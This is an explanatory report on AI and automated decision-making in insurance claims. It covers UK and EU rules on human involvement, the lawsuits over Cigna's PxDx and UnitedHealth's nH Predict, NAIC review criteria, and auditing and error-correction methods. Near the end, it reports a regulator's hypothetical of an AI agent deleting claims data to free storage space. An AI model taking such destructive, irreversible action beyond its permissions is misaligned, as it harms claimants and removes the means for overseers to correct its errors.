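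Under the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. For most data, an insurer no longer needs an exception to make such decisions. It may let software refuse a homeowner's burst pipe claim as long as it informs the homeowner of the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, calls this "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

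The rules are still stricter for health data. If a significant decision rests even partly on such data, the insurer may automate it only if one of two conditions is met. The first is that the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data involved. The second is that the decision is necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, and the processing also serves a substantial public interest recognised in law. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 includes handling insurance claims among the purposes that can meet the public interest requirement, so a UK health insurer may sometimes not need consent.

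Another restriction could affect fraud checks. The 2025 Act created a new legal ground for using personal data, called recognised legitimate interests, which includes preventing and detecting crime. An insurer that relies even partly on this ground for a significant decision may not automate that decision. It could avoid this by justifying its fraud scores on one of the GDPR's older grounds, provided it notices the restriction before it builds the system.

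The legislation does not define "meaningful". It only requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision results from profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone. A quick check might therefore be enough for a floor measurement but not for a refusal that rests on a fraud score. Ministers can make regulations specifying which kinds of involvement count.

The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), set out in draft on 31 March, is the best guide for now. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* says the regulator expects employers to ensure that a person is actively and genuinely involved, can influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority to change the outcome. The same statutory test applies to insurers.

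Several of the arrangements described earlier would probably fail that test. The physician who signs a refusal after ten seconds has the authority to change it but is hardly involved in deciding it. The same is true of an examiner who approves fifty payments with one click. An adjuster who has 24 hours to veto a payment could influence it, but is not actively or genuinely involved if they never look at the claim. An appeal to an adjuster the following week comes too late to count as involvement in the original decision, although the insurer must still offer it as a safeguard.

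To be meaningfully involved, a reviewer needs the competence to recognise a mistake, access to the facts, and enough time to consider them, as well as authority. An adjuster who spends ten minutes on a summary that omits the power cut is sincerely involved but has little chance of correcting the decision. It's not clear that UK law would treat that decision as solely automated.

Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* gives 29 May 2026 as the end of the consultation. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* expects final guidance later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice. Both are needed in practice, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

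The UK's approach gives less protection in principle, because it permits many decisions that EU law prohibits unless an exception applies. It may also lead to fewer token reviews, because insurers gain less from them. An EU insurer might avoid a prohibition by adding an adjuster's signature, while a UK insurer would avoid only the duty to provide safeguards. A claimant could well be better off with an openly automated refusal and a quick way to reach a person than with a refusal that an adjuster signed without reading.

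### The tests and the three levels

The table applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The SCHUFA judgment came after Brexit, so UK courts may consider it but don't have to follow it.

| Level and practice | EU, Article 22 | UK, Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Prohibited without an exception; stricter for health data | Usually allowed with safeguards; stricter for health data |
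| Augmentation, and the reviewer examines the claim | Not solely automated | Not solely automated |
| Augmentation, and the reviewer approves without looking | Probably solely automated | Probably solely automated |
| Support, and the output is one fact among several | Not solely automated | Not solely automated |
| Support, and the output settles almost every case | The output can itself be the decision | Unsettled; heavy use of profiling makes a finding of sole automation more likely |

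## Who answers for a wrong decision

Whether a person or a machine made a decision affects a claimant's rights, but it rarely changes whom the claimant can hold responsible. If an image model misses damp drywall after a pipe bursts and the owners receive $500 too little, their insurer owes them $500. It would owe the same if an adjuster had missed the drywall, or if an outside vendor owned the model.

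### Why the insurer stays responsible

The simplest basis for holding the insurer responsible is its contractual promise to pay for covered losses. The insurer can delegate the decision on a claim, but it still owes the money. The owners usually have no contract with the vendor or the adjuster, so suing either would be harder and seldom worth the trouble.

Many US states also let policyholders sue for bad faith, which roughly means that the insurer refused or delayed payment without a reasonable basis. Often the policyholder must also show that the insurer knew this or didn't care. The damages can go well beyond the unpaid claim. When an insurer uses software to decide claims, the test applies to what the company knew. If an internal audit in March found that the model kept missing damp drywall, and the insurer went on using it until October, affected homeowners would have a much better case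 than if nobody had noticed. A court could also treat a failure to audit as reckless in itself, so avoiding audits may not protect an insurer.

Regulators also hold the insurer responsible. The NAIC's rules on claims handling bind the insurer, and under the Model Bulletin a decision made with AI must meet the same legal standards as any other. CMS told Medicare Advantage insurers much the same in its 2024 memo on algorithms. Under European privacy law, the vendor can be responsible too. Since the SCHUFA judgment, a vendor whose score effectively settles a claim has its own duties to the claimant.

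### Who could have prevented the error

An insurer that wants to prevent the next error needs to know who could have stopped the last one.

| Level | Error | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | An old drywall price undervalues every kitchen repair | The vendor that supplies the prices, or the manager who allowed payments without checking a sample |
| Augmentation | The model proposes $2,500 and leaves out the damp drywall | The designer, the adjuster if they had time to look, or the manager who decided how much time they had |
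| Support | A summary leaves out the power cut | The designer of the summary, or the manager who allowed denials without a look at the full file |

Under automation there is no reviewer to blame, so responsibility falls on people such as the manager who set the fraud limit at 0.2. That manager's name probably appears in none of the files. The vendor may be best placed to notice a fault, because several insurers can report the same mistake to it, while each insurer sees only its own claims.

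Under augmentation, the manager's share of the blame is easy to overlook. Suppose, for illustration, that an examiner catches 30 of every 100 wrong recommendations when reviewing forty recommendations an hour, and would catch 60 when reviewing twenty. At the faster pace, 70 errors get through, including 30 that the examiner would have caught if the manager had set the slower target. Those 30 are the manager's share, because the examiner could hardly have prevented them without missing the target.

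When AI is used for support, the adjuster is formally responsible for the whole decision but is often the person least able to notice that a summary has left out a detail such as a power cut.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automated systems, coined the term "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a 2019 paper, Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly protect the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame for the system's failures. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The operators and pilots received much of the blame, although the design of the systems had limited what they could understand and do.

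The examiner with 90 seconds per claim fits this description fairly well. They didn't choose the model, the queue or the pace, but their name is on the decision. The insurer can truthfully say that a qualified person made it, so any mistake looks like one employee's lapse.

The idea fits less well in court. Claimants sue the company because it owes them money and can pay. The main defendants in all four lawsuits discussed below are companies. A reviewer risks discipline at work and, if they are a doctor or nurse, perhaps a complaint to a licensing board.

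The term applies when the insurer gives someone responsibility for a decision without the authority, information or time to change it. It doesn't apply to a physician who has ten minutes for a file and signs after ten seconds, because that physician had the chance to prevent the error and didn't take it.

### Four lawsuits

The table translates each side's position into the NAIC's terms, which are not necessarily the words the parties use.

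| Case | Level the insurer claims | Level the plaintiffs allege | Is it AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* | Augmentation | Automation, with a doctor's click | Disputed |
| *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* | Support | Automation | The company calls it a "care support tool" |
| *Barrows v. Humana* | Unconfirmed | Automation | The plaintiffs say so; the same tool as in *Lokken* |
| *Huskey v. State Farm* | Unconfirmed | Automation of extra checks | The plaintiffs blame "algorithmic" tools |

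### Cigna and the doctor's click

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023 over PxDx, a system that picks out bills that don't match preset criteria. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) sets out their allegations. The patients say Cigna's doctors refused these bills in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening the patients' files, and that over two months in 2022 the doctors refused more than 300,000 requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

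At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of work. A doctor who spent 20 minutes on a batch of 1,000 bills and then refused them all would produce the same average, so the figure doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each bill for 1.2 seconds.

The number comes from the news organisation ProPublica. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Cigna called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits rest on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

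A system that checks bills against fixed criteria is an algorithm, but it isn't AI if AI means a model that has learned from data. The distinction could matter under a statute, since Nebraska's limit on AI-based denials would probably not cover such a tool, while California's covers any software. It matters much less under these patients' health plans, in which they say Cigna promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary.

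Cigna argued that it had kept that promise, since the patients themselves say that doctors use the system. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument in March 2025, holding that the plan's wording does not let an algorithm decide even if "a medical director pushes the button". Because he was assuming at that stage that the allegations were true, he ruled on what the plan means and made no finding about what Cigna's doctors did.

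The ruling let a claim for breach of fiduciary duty proceed under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits. If that claim succeeds, the court could, for example, order Cigna to change its review process. But the judge dismissed every plaintiff's claim for the unpaid benefits because none had identified the plan terms that entitled them to the treatment. A patient could therefore prove that no doctor really decided their claim and still not get the bill paid.

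By late August 2026, two plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The case was sharing witnesses with *Snyder*, another class action about PxDx in Connecticut. The parties asked the judge to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to file their request to represent a class of patients. It is unconfirmed whether he agreed. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027.

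### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

The estate of Gene Lokken and other Medicare Advantage patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 over nH Predict. The tool compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how much care the patient will need after leaving hospital, including how long they will stay in a skilled nursing facility.

The patients allege that UnitedHealth used the estimate in place of a physician's judgement. They also allege that the company set staff a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days (Brown, 2023). The news site STAT had seen internal documents showing that employees could be disciplined or dismissed for missing the target. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, staff would have had more freedom in any one case.

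UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides anything. In 2023, a spokesperson told reporters that the tool was "used as a guide" for patients' families and the people who care for them (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the process. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't refuse it. They use the tool to plan the patient's discharge and to help choose the date of the next review. If a coordinator can't establish that more care is necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors. Only these physicians can refuse care, and the company says they do so without relying on the prediction.

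Both accounts could be partly right. Suppose nH Predict estimates that a patient will need 17 days of care. The coordinator schedules a review for day 17, can't tell whether the patient still qualifies, and refers the case. A medical director who has never seen the estimate then reviews the borderline case and ends coverage. The tool didn't recommend ending coverage, but it influenced when someone considered doing so. With an estimate of 25 days, the same patient might have had another week of care.

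If staff also risked dismissal for missing the predicted date, the estimate worked more like an instruction. This would be an odd variation on Elish's moral crumple zone, in which operators are blamed for failing to step in. These coordinators would have risked their jobs by stepping in, and the company would still have pointed to their clinical judgement.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims. He dismissed the bad-faith claim, one of the five, because deciding it would have required the court to judge whether the refusals, and the use of nH Predict to make them, were reasonable. Federal Medicare rules already govern how insurers make these decisions, and those rules override state law. The judge did not decide whether UnitedHealth had acted in good faith.

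The judge let the claims for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith and fair dealing, which courts read into contracts, continue. UnitedHealth had written in its policy documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about care. A court can decide, without applying Medicare's rules, whether the company kept that promise.

So the case depends on a sentence that UnitedHealth chose to write, and another insurer could avoid the problem by promising less. A typical home insurance policy doesn't promise that an adjuster will decide the claim, so this argument probably wouldn't help the homeowners with the burst pipe. They could still sue for bad faith under many states' laws, because the Medicare Act doesn't apply to their claim.

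Judge Tunheim also excused the patients from completing Medicare's four stages of appeal before suing. The patients allege that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few cases that got close to the final stage. If that is true, hardly any patient could have reached a court by the normal route.

By August 2026 the two sides were arguing over damages. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) says the patients want to recover part of their premiums because insurance without the promised review was worth less than they paid for it. UnitedHealth wants to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally do not reconsider a price that a regulator has approved. UnitedHealth Group's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion for Leave to Amend* (2026) argues that the patients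 first disclosed their theory of damages in April 2026. The patients reply that it was in their original complaint. It is unconfirmed whether the court has ruled on this.

*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave the patients until 14 September to submit expert evidence supporting a class action. As of August, no court had found that nH Predict replaced a physician in any patient's case.

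### Humana and State Farm

In *Plaintiffs’ First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023), JoAnne Barrows and four other patients accuse Humana of using nH Predict "in place of real doctors" to refuse care it owed them under Medicare Advantage plans. Humana's formal reply, any ruling and the state of the case in late 2026 are unconfirmed. *Lokken* concerns the same tool, so its evidence about how the tool works may be useful in both cases, but each insurer's staff could have used it quite differently.

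*Huskey v. State Farm* is about home insurance, so it is the closest of the four to the burst pipe. Cole and colleagues report that a Black homeowner and a white neighbour had similar roof damage but, according to the plaintiffs, went through very different claims processes. The plaintiffs argue that State Farm's fraud detection and claims processing tools led to racial disparities, but they don't accuse the company of deliberate discrimination. In 2023 the court let part of the case go ahead under the Fair Housing Act. Its status in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

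The alleged harm here is extra scrutiny, so each decision could have been reasonable. An adjuster who receives a claim with a high fraud score has good reason to ask for more documents, and can't see whether the scores lead to more of these requests for Black homeowners. Only someone who compares the totals for different groups could notice. If the plaintiffs are right, the people who chose the score and its threshold could have prevented the disparity, while adjusters reviewing each claim could have done little to stop it.

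### The Senate investigation

In October 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers refuse care after a hospital stay. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarises the report as finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth, the firm that runs nH Predict, in 2019.

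That is a large change, and it's reasonable to suspect that the new process caused it, but it's harder to attribute it to the model. In 2019 UnitedHealth brought in a whole company, with its own staff, training and review schedule as well as its software. Care after a hospital stay also includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where the court accepted that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict. A higher denial rate also doesn't show how many refusals were wrong.

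A good test would compare nursing facilities, where naviHealth used the tool, with the other facilities, where it didn't, before and after 2019. The patients in *Lokken* can obtain documents about nursing facilities from 2017 onwards. But the court refused their request for documents on policies at the other facilities, so they may struggle to make the comparison.

### Vendor contracts

An insurer that has to answer for a vendor's mistake can try to recover its losses from the vendor, but whether it succeeds depends on the contract. Under an indemnity clause, the vendor agrees to cover certain losses, but a separate clause often caps the total it must pay.

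The vendor's old drywall price left 6,000 owners $60 short each, so the insurer owes them $360,000. It can't fairly pass that sum on to the vendor, because it owed the owners that money from the start. Its real losses are the cost of reopening the files, the interest and any fine. If those come to $250,000 and the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees of $100,000, the insurer bears the other $150,000. The vendor therefore has less reason than the insurer to check the prices.

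The Model Bulletin suggests that insurers seek contract terms that let them audit a vendor and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators' investigations. An insurer without these terms may have to defend a model it can't inspect. Insurers would also benefit from advance notice of model updates and access to old versions, without which they may be unable to reconstruct a decision from last year. A small insurer buying from a large software company may lack the bargaining power to get any of these terms.

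Ownership of the tool also affects how patients can get records about it. A subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth in 2020, and naviHealth is a defendant in *Lokken*, so the patients can demand its documents directly. But naviHealth also works for other insurers' plans. If Humana did use nH Predict, the records of the tool's design belong to a competitor's subsidiary that Barrows and the others haven't sued, so they would have to seek those records from an outside company.

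### What claimants can find out

In March 2026, the court in *Lokken* ruled on what UnitedHealth had to disclose about nH Predict during discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents.

| UnitedHealth must disclose | UnitedHealth need not disclose |
|---|---|
| How the tool works, its goals, and whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions | Its source code, data and rules, and the medical guidelines behind it |
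| Who designed, approved and introduced it | Documents on facilities that don't use it |
| The savings expected from buying naviHealth to handle this care | The company's overall value, revenue and profits |
| Government investigations into its use | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Its AI Review Board's oversight of the tool, and the board's members | |
| Evaluation, pay and discipline of the staff who make recommendations on this care | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |

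This division seems sensible, because the source code might explain why the tool predicted 17 days for a patient, but the staff records are much better evidence of what happened to a coordinator who approved 25 days. UnitedHealth objected that whole lines of questioning rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The court answered that the parties could argue about that later and that the documents were relevant either way.

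National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) predicts that the same principles will apply to other kinds of insurance. They probably will where an insurer has made a similar promise about who decides. But the documents are relevant in *Lokken* because of UnitedHealth's promise about clinical staff and physicians. Homeowners would need another reason why it matters who decided their claim, such as the duty to investigate reasonably.

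Claimants also have to reach discovery. Three of the six plaintiffs in the Cigna case lost most of their claims before discovery began because they couldn't show that PxDx had handled their bills. Julie Kessel, a medical officer at Cigna, stated that the company sends a separate letter with every PxDx refusal and had no such letters for these three patients. The three suspected that Cigna often hid its use of PxDx but had no evidence, so the judge accepted Kessel's account.

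Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, did have a letter from 2016 that mentioned PxDx. The judge held that he had brought two of his claims too late, partly because the letter could have alerted him years earlier. A patient therefore needs to know at the time of the refusal whether software played a part, and to understand why that matters.

### Records that would show who decided

To show who made a decision, the insurer needs to record more than the reviewer's name and the date. The log also needs to include what the model displayed, which documents the reviewer opened and for how long, and whether they decided the claim individually or in a batch. If a physician refused 1,000 bills in 20 minutes without opening a file, the decisions were automated in practice. The insurer has a strong defence if the log shows that the reviewer spent nine minutes on one file and called the patient's doctor.

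Time alone is weak evidence, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. It is more convincing when combined with the kind of material the court ordered disclosed in *Lokken*, such as targets, bonuses and disciplinary warnings. An insurer should also record who approved each threshold and what they knew about its effects, because under automation that person may have come closer than anyone else to deciding the claim.

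Some insurers may prefer not to create records that a claimant's lawyer could later demand. But an insurer whose reviewers work carefully loses its best evidence of that care if it keeps no records. The records would also protect reviewers, because an examiner accused of missing an obvious error could point to the target of forty claims an hour and the manager who set it.

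## Testing human review and correcting errors

A log that records a reviewer spending nine minutes on a file does not show whether the review improved the decision. The NAIC's supplement for examiners has addressed this problem only gradually. An early draft mentioned "human-in-the-loop supervision" without explaining what would qualify. Version 5.0, in NAIC (2026), included questions for insurers about whether there was a human in the loop and whether the system handled a high volume of transactions. Version 7.0, from November 2026, adds criteria for judging the review itself.

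### The criteria and how to pass them on paper

The first column below follows the account of version 7.0 in The Legal 500. The other two suggest evidence an examiner could request and ways a process without meaningful human review might still pass.

| Criterion | Evidence to request | How an empty process might pass |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer has real authority to reverse, modify or escalate a decision, and overrides happen and are on record | Account permissions, the override log, what became of each override | Supervisors quietly undo the overrides |
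| The reviewer has the experience and qualifications to evaluate the tool's performance | Qualifications, training records, results on test cases | Everyone passes the same short online course |
| The design of the review supports effective oversight, and measures such as override and escalation rates show that it works | Those rates, workload targets, time spent on each file | Staff meet an expected override rate with trivial changes |

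Claims software can prevent adjusters from using authority that their job description gives them. Suppose an adjuster can accept a proposed payment of $1,400 with one click but needs a supervisor's signature to pay more. An examiner could check the account permissions for this restriction, then compare how often supervisors reversed increases and cuts.

An adjuster with authority over a claim may have no authority over the model. If the model uses an outdated drywall price, an adjuster who notices can correct one payment, but thousands of others stay wrong unless someone can stop the model. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*, regulators are looking at who can challenge a model's output and who can intervene when its performance deteriorates. An insurer's escalation records should therefore cover reports about the model as well as difficult claims referred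 to senior colleagues.

The competence criterion concerns knowledge of the tool, so a reviewer with twenty years of claims experience may not meet it. The reviewer also has to know, for example, that the image model can't detect moisture behind a wall. Training certificates are weak evidence of this knowledge, since the physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse with flawed advice despite their training. An examiner could instead ask several reviewers separately where the tool tends to go wrong, and compare their answers with the insurer's test results.

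The third criterion is the closest to a test of whether the review works, but the rates it mentions are not enough to show this on their own. As the earlier calculation showed, reviewers with the same override rate can be excellent, useless or harmful. Escalation rates have a similar weakness, because a nervous reviewer may escalate every awkward claim and the senior colleague may send each one back with the model's answer.

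Edin Imsirovic of AM Best told the working group that a company should be able to show an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. An insurer with a million claims can surely find one good example, so this standard is easy to meet. He also said he would look for a pattern rather than a single document, and that a monitoring dashboard is weak evidence if it never leads to change. The examiner should therefore choose which claims to review and ask what the insurer did after its monitoring found a problem.

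How much proof an insurer needs will probably vary between states. The Legal 500 reports that the Supplement leaves examiners to decide, using their existing handbooks, when an insurer's word is enough and when they need corroboration. Several commenters had proposed formal standards of evidence, but the working group did not adopt them.

### What the logs can show

Checking whether reviewers spend longer on longer files is more useful than calculating the average time per file, which is easy to misread. If a five-page file and a 60-page file both take 80 seconds, nobody is reading all 60 pages. This check is also harder to fake than a minimum review time, because a reviewer who leaves files open while doing something else will not usually match the delay to the number of pages.

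Reviewers' override rates are comparable only if the reviewers receive similar claims. Suppose an insurer randomly divides 5,000 small water claims among ten adjusters, who together override 6% of recommendations. Each would override about 30, and chance alone would put most of them between 20 and 40. An adjuster with 3 overrides, or with 80, is reviewing claims differently from the rest. A manager can use these counts to decide whose files to read first, but not to judge whether that adjuster is better or worse.

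A low override rate means different things for different types of claim. It may be fine for vets' bills, because the model only has to read an invoice. It is more worrying for frozen pipes, where the right decision may depend on a phone call about a power cut, because it suggests that nobody is making the call. The insurer should also count overrides that raise a payment separately from those that cut it.

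If the override rate falls from 6% to 2% over a year, the model may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking its output. The insurer can't tell which from the logs, so it needs some claims for which it already knows the right answer.

### Planted errors

One way to test human review is to plant wrong recommendations. The insurer takes a claim, alters the model's recommendation in a known way, and puts it in the reviewer's normal queue. A second employee intercepts the result so that the claimant never receives the wrong amount. The claim should be real and open because a good adjuster may phone the claimant, and no one could answer for an invented claim. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags.

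The planted errors have to resemble the mistakes the model makes. In the experiment with emissions figures, people caught most garbled numbers but missed most errors that depended on definitions. An insurer that plants mostly misplaced decimal points will therefore overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. The set should include a misapplied rot exclusion, a missing wall, and both recommendations that are too low and recommendations that are too high.

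Planted errors also have to be rare, since reviewers who find an error in every tenth file will become unusually alert. If one recommendation in 200 contains a planted error, an examiner who reviews forty an hour will see one about every five hours. Staff should know that the insurer runs such tests, but not which claims they involve. Knowing about the tests may also make them more careful with every claim, which would be a benefit.

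A handful of planted errors is too few to measure one reviewer's catch rate precisely. If a team catches 30 of 50 planted errors, its true catch rate is probably between 45% and 74%. For a reviewer who catches 3 of 5, the plausible range is 15% to 95%, which is too wide to justify discipline or a bonus. An insurer can judge a team after a few weeks but needs many months of results to judge an individual.

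Planting errors is harder to justify in prior authorization, because delaying a scan to test a reviewer could harm the patient. An insurer could test reviewers on closed cases instead, since they mostly work from records anyway.

### Blind review and a group without the model

Planted errors test reviewers only on the kinds of mistake that someone thought to include. In a blind second review, another adjuster decides the same claim from the full file without seeing the recommendation, the model's summary or the first decision. This can reveal kinds of error that nobody expected.

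However, a disagreement doesn't prove that the first adjuster was wrong. Two careful people can differ on whether the owners of a frozen pipe took reasonable care, so the insurer needs to know how often adjusters disagree when neither uses the model. Suppose that figure is 12%, and that blind reviewers disagree with model-assisted colleagues on 130 of 1,000 claims, or 13%. The model can still have changed how much is paid, even though the two rates are almost the same. Without the model, the disagreements should split roughly evenly between higher and lower payments. If the blind reviewer would have paid more in 100 of the 130 claims, the assisted decisions are too low on average, or at least lower than adjusters would choose on their own.

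An insurer can also randomly send some claims to adjusters who see no recommendation. Suppose adjusters refuse 14% of 1,000 claims with the model and 10% of 1,000 similar claims without it. The four-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, although the true difference could be anywhere from about one to seven points. This comparison measures the whole effect of introducing the model, including any anchoring that the adjusters don't notice. It can't show which group was right, so blind reviewers would still have to examine a sample from both.

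One objection is that claimants in the group without the model may get slower or worse decisions. If the model is good, this harms them and is a reason to keep the group small. But an insurer that has never made the comparison doesn't know whether its model makes decisions faster or better.

### How many files to audit

Most audits are simpler than this, with someone checking a random sample of finished claims. If a share $p$ of all decisions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of $n$ files contains at least one error is

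$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 2% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 149 files has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong decision, because $0.98^{149}$ is just under 0.05. A sample of this size is useful to an examiner who wants to know whether errors occur at all.

Finding one error in 149 files gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. The observed rate is 0.7%, but the result is compatible with a true rate of anything from about 0.02% to 3.7%. On 10,000 claims, that could mean anywhere from two wrong decisions to 370. At a true rate of 2%, the auditor would expect about three errors but would find exactly one around 15% of the time. The auditor needs about 750 files to estimate a rate near 2% to within one percentage point, and about 3,000 to estimate it to within half a point.

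If none of the 149 files contains an error, the auditor can be 95% confident that the overall error rate is below about 2%. But the sample could still miss a serious problem that affects a small group. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 40 of 10,000 claims, all from households that lost power. A random sample of 149 has only a 45% chance of including at least one of them.

Denials also need their own sample. If one claim in ten ends in denial, 149 random files will include only about 15 denials, far too few for a test. An examiner concerned about denials should draw all 149 files from denied claims, and perhaps another sample from claims paid at less than the claimant asked for.

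The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who notices only 60% of them has an 83% chance of finding one in 149 files, and needs 249 files to bring that chance back to 95%. An auditor who reads the same faulty summary as the adjuster will miss the same facts however large the sample.

### What appeals can't prove

Insurers often cite appeals as evidence that their decisions are sound, but critics draw the opposite conclusion. Using figures that insurers report to the federal government, KFF, a health policy research organisation, counted about 53 million prior authorization decisions by Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024. The insurers refused 7.7% of requests in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers at least partly reversed about 81% of the refusals appealed.

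Appeals are much rarer among people with plans from HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual insurance. According to KFF, insurers refused 19% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks in 2023. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of refusals, and insurers upheld 56% of those appealed. These figures mostly concern bills after treatment, so they aren't directly comparable with the Medicare ones. Neither set separates refusals that involved AI from those that did not.

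At the Medicare rates, 1,000 refusals lead to 115 appeals, of which 93 succeed and 22 fail. If every appeal was decided correctly, 93 of the appealed refusals were wrong and 22 were right. Nobody has checked the other 885, so the total number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 93 to 978.

Either end of that range is plausible. Doctors may appeal only strong cases, which would mean few of the 885 were wrong, or the sickest and busiest people may give up, which would mean many were. The 81% doesn't help decide between these explanations because it describes only the people who appealed.

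The figure of 93 is not quite a firm minimum either, because a doctor may have sent a missing record with the appeal. The first reviewer could then have been right on the documents available. An insurer may fairly leave such a case out of a reviewer's error count, but if it could have asked for the record and didn't, the process still failed the patient.

The obvious remedy is to check some of the refusals that nobody appealed. If an independent clinician reviewed a random 100 of the 885 and found 20 wrong, that would suggest about 177 wrong refusals in the whole group and 270 in total, with a plausible range for the total of roughly 205 to 350. The 100 reviews would have reduced the width of that range from 885 to about 145.

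### Correcting errors at each level

Under automation, the insurer can reprocess the affected claims in bulk, but this may take more than recalculating them. Suppose the software refused any frozen-pipe claim from March onwards in which the thermostat fell below 12°C, and in October someone realises the rule ignored power cuts. The insurer first suspends the rule for new claims, then uses its logs to list every refusal the rule produced.

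Staff can't just recalculate these payments, as they could if the error were an old drywall price, because the software didn't collect information about the power and none of the files contain it. The insurer could match addresses and dates to the electricity company's outage records, then write to the remaining owners to ask. It shouldn't wait for them to complain, since most don't know the rule was faulty.

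A person should check a sample of the new results before any money goes out, because a hasty repair can introduce another fault. The insurer should also pay each underpaid household in full. Offsetting underpayments against overpayments to other people would balance the insurer's books but leave those households short of money.

Errors can be corrected in bulk only if the data survives. At the August meeting, Gennady Stolyarov, who represents Nevada on the working group, contrasted a chatbot that misinforms a customer with an AI agent that deletes the company's claims data to free up storage space. A person can correct the chatbot's mistake, but the deletion may be impossible to undo. An agent that pays claims therefore should not have permission to delete claims records.

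In version 5.0 of the NAIC supplement, insurers report for each high-risk model whether any action has been taken against them, including remediation and restitution. An insurer that found its own mistake and repaid everyone might have nothing to report, just like an insurer that never looked for mistakes. Examiners would learn more by asking for every bulk correction, regardless of who prompted it.

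Errors are harder to correct under augmentation, because adjusters will have handled the same bad recommendation in different ways. Suppose the model left damp drywall out of 1,000 repair estimates. Adjusters accepted 700 of them, fully corrected 200, and raised the other 100 by too little because they stayed close to the first figure. The insurer should reopen the 800 estimates that are still too low, but a search for accepted recommendations would find only 700. The other 100 appear in the records as successful overrides.

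Retraining makes sense if one adjuster misses errors that colleagues catch, but if almost everyone misses the same planted error, the cause is more likely to be the screen design or the workload. The insurer could, for instance, leave the payment box empty until the adjuster has viewed the photographs, or lower the target of forty recommendations an hour. It should then plant the same kind of error again to check whether adjusters catch it more often.

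When a model only supports the adjuster, correcting an error means restoring evidence the adjuster never saw. If the insurer stored the model's summaries, software can compare them with the full files and flag any that left out something important. Someone who did not make the first decision should then read the omitted passage and decide the claim again. A corrected summary also has to replace the old one, or a later appeal reviewer may repeat the mistake.

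If the insurer didn't store its summaries, the only reliable course is to read the full files, starting with refusals and reduced payments.

### Telling claimants and correcting their data

All of these tests happen inside the company. Claimants could catch some errors sooner, but only if they know which facts the insurer used. The European rules give people a right to contest automated decisions. In the United States, the NAIC is still gathering views on disclosure. Humphreys lists the open questions as who should disclose the use of AI, and what, where and how often they should disclose.

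Version 5.0's checklist covers whether insurers identify, track and address complaints that result from AI systems, and how they notify consumers "as appropriate". How well insurers identify these complaints depends partly on what they tell consumers. The owners of the burst pipe will complain that their payment is too low, not that an image model missed the drywall, so an insurer that counts only complaints mentioning AI will find very few. It could get a much better count by checking the claim log for each complaint to see whether a model played a part.

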